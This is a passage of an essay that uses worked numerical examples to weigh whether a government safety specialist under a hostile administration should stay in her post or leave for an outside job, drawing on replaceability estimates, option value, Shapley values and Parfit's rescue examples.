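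The government must also have a post to offer her. An agency can reinstate many former career employees without making them compete again, but she would not normally qualify if she had held only a term appointment. Either way, under the current hiring order, her return would need the same approval as any other backfill.

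## Estimating the value of staying

To choose between her post and a job outside government, the specialist has to value both in the same units. In this section, 100 units is what she achieves in a year if her leaders use all her work. Every number in the examples is invented, and the values here replace those in earlier examples.

Let v be her yearly value in the post. For each thing that could happen to the post after she resigns, let p_k be its probability and v_k what the post would then be worth per year. The symbol Σ means that she multiplies the two for every outcome and adds up the results:

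value of staying = v − Σ (p_k × v_k)

The sum is the average value of the post without her. The outcomes must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1.

Planning only for the most likely outcome can lead to the wrong choice, though it is simpler. *What We Together Do*, a 1988 draft paper by the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes ten miners trapped by rising water, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Rescuers can close one of three gates. The first saves all ten miners if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, the second does the reverse, and the third saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close the third gate, although they know one of the others would save all ten, because each of the others saves only five on average.

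### A worked example

| What follows the resignation | Value per year | Probability in normal times | Probability under a hostile administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally expert successor | 95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A less expert successor | 40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A successor opposed to the work | −30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Abolition of the post | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A vacancy | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **Average value of the post without her** | | **69** | **22** |
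| **Value of staying** | | **31** | **78** |

The equally expert successor is worth 95 instead of 100 because the handover takes a few weeks. Abolishing the post is worth 10 because the agency gives some of the duties to other people, whereas nobody covers them when the post is vacant.

If the specialist resigns in normal times, the post keeps 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 40 = 69 of its 100 units. If she resigns under the hostile administration, it keeps 9.5 + 12 − 1.5 + 2 = 22. The value of staying therefore rises from 31 to 78, although she does the same work. If she had planned only for the most likely outcome under that administration, a vacancy, she would have estimated it at 100.

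Almost all of the rise comes from the lower chance of an equally expert successor, which accounts for a loss of 47.5 units, compared with only 1.5 for the chance of an opposed successor. An official who worries mainly about an opposed successor may therefore be overlooking the larger risk that her successor will be less expert.

### When leaders ignore the work

The figure of 78 holds only if the administration uses everything she produces. If it ignores 60% of the work, whoever does it, her value in the post falls to 40 and the average value of what follows her resignation falls to 8.8. Staying is then worth 31.2 units, almost the same as in normal times.

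A hostile administration thus makes her harder to replace but less influential. The two effects happen to cancel here, but staying would be worth about 55 units if leaders used 70% of the work and about 8 if they used 10%.

Multiplying every value by 0.4 is a simplification, because leaders who ignore a safety evaluator might listen closely to a successor who shares their views. The opposed successor would then still be worth −30 instead of −12, but the value of staying would rise only to 32.1.

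It matters more whether all her work goes through these leaders. If 30% of it goes to another agency that uses all of it, and the leaders use 40% of the rest, the share of her work that gets used is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. Staying is then worth about 45 units, assuming a successor's work would reach the same people in the same proportions.

### The outside job and its next-best candidate

The value of taking the outside job also depends on who would otherwise fill it. Suppose the specialist's work there would be worth 90 units a year and the next-best candidate's 60, so she would add 30 by taking the job. That is slightly less than the 31.2 units she would add by staying, and far less than the 78 she would add if her leaders used all her work. Under the hostile administration, she does more good by staying if leaders use more than about 38% of her work, because 0.38 × 78 is roughly 30.

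The next-best candidate's value is hard to guess from the number of applicants. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated the gap between the best and second-best applicants. If ability follows a bell curve, the gap shrinks as more people apply and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations. If one standard deviation among applicants were worth 20 units a year, the specialist would add 6 units a year by taking the job, rather than 30.

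The simulation gave the opposite result for a log-normal distribution, in which most people are mediocre at the job and a few are far better. A larger pool is then more likely to contain one outstanding person, so the gap grows. 80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution is closer to the truth, and thought that people who would be very bad at a job, or far too good for it, might not apply. It also found that errors in assessing applicants shrink the gap, because the employer's favourite may rank first partly by having a good day at the interview.

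An outside evaluator that hires several people at once may lose less by missing one of them. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. If the specialist were the last of ten people chosen, the evaluator would lose very little by hiring the eleventh applicant instead.

The 30 units also leave out any extra good the next-best candidate would do elsewhere after losing the job to her.

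### Staying first and leaving later

She may be able to do both jobs in turn. Suppose she expects the administration to dismiss her after 0.8 of the year, and the outside evaluator would still hire her then. Over the year she would add:

0.8 × 31.2 + 0.2 × 30 = 30.96

A term appointee with eight months left can do the same calculation. If she serves out her term and then takes the outside job, she adds 30.8, a little more than the 30 she would add by leaving today.

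If the offer lapses and she finds nothing else useful to do, the last part is worth nothing and she adds only 24.96 units, so she would do better to leave at once. With these numbers, waiting makes sense only if she is at least 84% sure of getting the later job. The loss is larger over a longer period. Over two years, she would add 60 units by leaving now, but still only 24.96 if she stayed until she was dismissed and the offer had gone.

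The calculation assumes that the outside employer would hire the next-best candidate now and take the specialist when another place comes free. If it instead kept the job empty for her for 0.8 of the year, it would lose 48 units of the next-best candidate's work, and waiting would do more harm than good. She should therefore ask whether the employer would fill the job in the meantime, as well as whether it would keep her offer open.

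The administration may also have a successor ready when it dismisses her. If that person were certain to oppose the work, the post would be worth −12 instead of 8.8 for the rest of the year. Staying until the dismissal would then add only 26.8 units, less than leaving now would.

Waiting has another advantage if she expects to learn something. Suppose that within six months she will find out whether leaders will use 70% of her work or only 10%, and both are equally likely. The average is still 40%, so staying all year regardless of what she learns is still worth 31.2 units. But she could instead stay for six months, which is worth 15.6 units, and then decide. If leaders will use 70%, she stays and adds another 27.3 units; if they will use only 10%, she leaves for the outside job and adds 15. Her average total for the year is then 36.75 units, so the chance to decide later is worth about 5.5.

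Economists call this option value. It disappears if the outside offer lapses before she learns the answer. Resigning first and returning if the news is good would usually be much harder.

### Adding protest and harm

A public resignation may achieve something that a quiet one would not. Suppose it has a 2% chance of leading the White House to let the centre publish again, which would be worth 200 units across the office. The protest is worth 4 units on average. But it might anger the leaders who choose her successor. If it made an opposed successor 10 percentage points more likely, the average loss would be about 2.1 units. The net gain of 1.9 units would raise the value of leaving from 30 to 31.9, slightly above the 31.2 from staying.

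Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that ignoring small chances is a mistake when the stakes are large. A nuclear engineer, for example, should care about a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people. The specialist should therefore count a 2% chance. But if she had written 4%, the estimated value of protest would have risen by another 4 units, which is more than the difference between her options. She needs some reason for the figure, such as a case in which the same leaders reversed a decision after bad publicity.

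She may also have to do harm in order to stay. Suppose her leaders would make her sign misleading reports that do 10 units of damage a year. Under the hostile administration, there is only a 40% chance that an equally or less expert successor would replace her and sign them too. (The opposed successor's value already includes this kind of damage.) On average, her departure would prevent 6 of the 10 units. Staying would then be worth 25.2, and leaving would be better. The excuse that somebody else would sign the reports is weaker when an agency rarely replaces people who leave.

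This counts only the consequences, and she may have moral reasons to refuse to sign in any case. With both additions, she should stay if:

f × (v − Σ p_k × v_k) − h > (o − c) + r

Here f is the share of the work that leaders use, and h is the harm she would do that would not otherwise happen. o is her value in the outside job, and c is the next-best candidate's value in that job. r is the net effect of a protest, which is zero if she would resign quietly.

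### When colleagues may leave too

The formula considers her resignation in isolation, but a team can often keep working after one departure and not after the next. Suppose four evaluators run the centre's biological tests, three are enough, and the agency replaces nobody. The tests are worth 200 units a year, adjusted for how much leaders use them. The government loses nothing when one evaluator leaves, but it loses all 200 units a year when a second does.

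*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes such benefits as "lumpy". In its example, a farmer needs to move a rock that takes two people to lift. The first person to arrive can't move it alone, so all the benefit appears when the second arrives, even though the job needs both. A farmer who concluded from the first person that workers were useless would never clear the field. The specialist would make the opposite mistake if she saw a colleague leave without damage and concluded that she could do the same.

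The Shapley value gives each person a share that does not depend on who arrived first. It averages what each person adds over every order in which the four evaluators could join an empty office. There are 24 such orders, and whoever comes third adds all 200 units because the tests can then begin. The specialist comes third in 6 of the 24 orders, so her share is 6 × 200 / 24 = 50. The others also get 50 each, and the four shares add up to 200.

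Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommended that people who want to do good maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual value. In his example, two donors with $1,000 each can fund either a joint project worth 15 units, which needs both donations, or separate projects worth 10 units each. If each assumes that the other will join, each has a counterfactual value of 15 in the joint project, so they may choose it and produce 15 units in total. Each donor's Shapley value in the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who maximised Shapley value would choose the separate projects and produce 20.

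Suppose each of the four evaluators could take an outside job and add 30 units more there than the next-best candidate would. The table gives the combined total for the government and the outside jobs, for a team whose tests are worth 200 units and for one whose tests are worth 80.

| Number who leave | Tests worth 200 | Tests worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 80 |
| 1 | 230 | 110 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |
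| 3 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 |

Shapley shares give the right answer for the less valuable tests. Each evaluator's share is 20, less than the 30 she could add outside, so all four leave and produce a total of 120. If they decided one at a time by marginal value (what each person's departure would change), one would leave and three would stay, for a total of 110.

For the more valuable tests, deciding by shares leads to the wrong choice. Each evaluator's share is 50 and an outside job is worth 30, so all four stay. The total is then 200, but it would be 230 if one of them left.

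Parfit had described this error 35 years before Sempere's article. In his first example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred miners. A person who could save ten others elsewhere joins them, although a fifth rescuer is ready to take her place. She claims a fifth of the credit, equal to twenty lives, but ten people die needlessly. In his second example, there are only four possible rescuers, and all four are needed. If one leaves to save fifty people elsewhere because a quarter of the credit is only twenty-five lives, a hundred people die. Parfit advised choosing whatever leads to the best result overall and ignoring how many other people helped to cause it.

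*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* considers the objection that if each of the four rescuers in the second mission could save fifty people elsewhere, but counts the full hundred as the value of joining, they may all join and save a hundred people instead of two hundred. The article replies that comparing the alternatives carefully removes the problem. That is true for a rescuer who knows what the others will do. She should join if the other three are certain to join, and save the fifty if one of them is certain to leave. But four rescuers who each expect the others to join can still end up with the worse result unless they talk.

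In 1984 Parfit thought that people should sometimes judge an act by what a whole group does together, but in the 1988 draft he wrote that this was never necessary. He argued that each person should instead predict what the others will do and choose the act with the best expected result.

The specialist's departure destroys the valuable tests only if exactly one of her three colleagues also leaves. If each colleague independently has a probability q of leaving, the chance of that is 3 × q × (1 − q)². When q is 5%, this chance is about 14%, so the expected loss from her departure is 27 units and she should take the outside job. When q is 10%, the chance is about 24%, the expected loss is 49 units, and she should stay. When q is 80%, the chance falls to about 10% because the team will probably collapse whatever she does, so she should again take the outside job.

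Colleagues rarely decide independently. If her resignation made it 20 percentage points more likely that exactly one of the others would leave, the average loss would be 40 units, even if all three would certainly have stayed otherwise. So before resigning from such a team, she should find out who else is thinking of it.

The best solution may be for the four to agree on who leaves. Commenters under *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* discussed three groups that could each spend 2 trying to develop a vaccine worth 8, with an independent 50% chance of success. The expected gain is 2 if one or two groups try, but only 1 if all three do. Each group's Shapley share is still positive, at a third, so all three might go ahead. One commenter suggested that the groups meet and decide how many will try. Another replied that a group should compare its share with what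 else it could do with the money, rather than with zero, but that helps only if the group has a better use for the money.

Côté and Steuwer thought that calculating Shapley values for aid projects would take far more information than anyone has. Four colleagues in one office are in a much better position, because they know which tests need which people. They could let whoever has the best outside offer go first and ask the others to stay until the agency hires someone. Shapley values are still useful for dividing credit afterwards, but each evaluator should decide whether to leave based on her marginal value and her best prediction of what the others will do.

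### Where the numbers come from

The office's last five departures are a good starting point for estimating the probabilities. Suppose one led to an equally expert successor, one led to a less expert successor, and three posts are still empty after a year. If those proportions continued, the post would keep 27 units on average, and staying would be worth 73 before allowing for how much work leaders ignore. If one of the three empty posts had gone to an equally expert person, staying would be worth only 54. Adding one imaginary case of each of the five outcomes, as in Laplace's rule, gives 75. This at least keeps the specialist from treating an outcome as impossible because she has not seen it yet.

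Departures that predate the hiring committees are less informative. If she has too few recent cases, she can check her figures against the government-wide replacement rate of about one in five.

She should then ask whether the department has money and headcount for a successor. If it has neither, she can add the 40% chance of an equally or less expert successor to the chance that the post stays vacant. The post would then keep only 0.5 units after she left, and with leaders using 40% of the work, staying would be worth 39.8 units instead of 31.2. Asking directly about her own post may be unwise, because her manager could guess that she is leaving. She can instead ask how the staffing plan treats vacancies in general, or what happened to the last request to replace someone.

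To estimate her own value, v, she can list what she did in the past year and mark which tasks a successor would probably take on. Some of them won't be in the job description. In *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a policy worker traced part of their impact to new ideas of their own and to being available during emergencies such as COVID-19. An equally skilled successor might do every assigned task without contributing in either of these ways. But a single dramatic year can mislead her. If a crisis in which she would add 100 units happens once in ten years, it adds an average of 10 units per year.

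An official deciding whether to stay may well overestimate how much the office needs her. She remembers the problems she solved but sees little of what her colleagues do, and she may compare herself at her best with a successor in their first month. She can check her estimate against her last long absence. If colleagues ran her tests during three months of leave, they could probably do so again. A two-week holiday is weaker evidence, because they could put off the difficult work until she came back.

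She can also ask three people who know the work, such as former colleagues, to estimate what a less expert successor would achieve. They should not see her figure or each other's, since people tend to adjust their answers towards one they have already heard. Suppose she wrote 40 and they write 50, 60 and 70. If she uses their middle estimate of 60, the post keeps 28 units instead of 22. The value of staying then falls from 31.2 to 28.8, which makes the outside job better.

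Overestimating her importance to the office makes staying look better than it is, but overestimating her ability in general inflates the value of both jobs and, in this example, makes leaving look better than it is. Suppose she is 20% less productive than she thinks. Her value in government is then 80, and staying is worth 0.4 × (80 − 22) = 23.2. Outside, her work is worth 72, but she adds only 12 because the next-best candidate there is strong.

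### Which number changes the answer

The two options in the worked example are only 1.2 units apart, so small errors in the inputs can reverse the result. The table shows the result when one input changes and the others stay the same. A positive figure favours staying.

| Input | Range | Staying minus leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her work that leaders use | 20% to 70% | −14.4 to +24.6 |
| Value of the next-best candidate outside | 45 to 75 | −13.8 to +16.2 |
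| Her own value in the post | 80 to 120 | −6.8 to +9.2 |
| Chance of an equally expert successor | 0% to 40% | +5.0 to −10.2 |
| Value of a less expert successor | 20 to 70 | +3.6 to −2.4 |
| Value of an opposed successor | −100 to 0 | +2.6 to +0.6 |

The value of the opposed successor is the only input that never changes whether staying or leaving is worth more. If the official would be worth 105 units outside instead of 90, leaving would be ahead by 13.8 units, and only two of the six inputs could reverse that. Changing the value of the next-best candidate could put staying ahead by barely a unit, and changing the share of her work that leaders use could put it ahead by 9.6.

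The ranges are guesses, and a different official might be sure of one number and have no idea of another. But under a hostile administration, the share of an official's work that leaders use will often matter most, because it multiplies the whole value of staying. In normal times, when leaders use most of the work, it matters more how likely a successor is and how good that person would be. The specialist would therefore learn more by tracing what happened to her last ten reports than by refining her estimate of who might replace her.

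If the options are still close after that, the calculation cannot show which is better. In its 2015 correction, 80,000 Hours advised people who could not estimate their replaceability to rely on more robust considerations, such as how well a job suits them and whether it builds useful skills. An evaluator whose options come out at 31.2 and 30 units, too close to tell apart, can reasonably choose the job in which she would learn more.
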